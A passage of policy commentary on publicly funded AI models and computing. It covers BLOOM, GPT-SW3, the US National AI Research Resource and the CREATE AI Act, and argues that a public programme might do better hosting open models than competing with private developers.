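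Governments already support some AI models and computing power. Researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and Sweden funded GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT had been weak in Nordic languages. The United States has a pilot National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, and the CREATE AI Act would make it permanent. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that in September 2026 ten House members urged their leaders to act on the bill.

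Tan and colleagues take seriously the objection that public AI would be slow, inefficient and open to capture by private interests, but reply that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. Hubble is an awkward example, since it launched about seven years late with a faulty mirror. It was worth repairing because nobody else had anything like it, but a language model that arrived a year late would have to compete with better models that were already free.

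Their own figures suggest how hard it would be to attract users. In May 2025 people were downloading the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 about 6 million times a month, compared with 29,000 for a similar-sized OLMo model from the non-profit Ai2. A public programme might do better to host and improve the best open models, whoever trained them, than to try to outdo their developers. Hosting would make open models more useful to people without their own hardware, but the programme would still depend on companies continuing to publish their weights.
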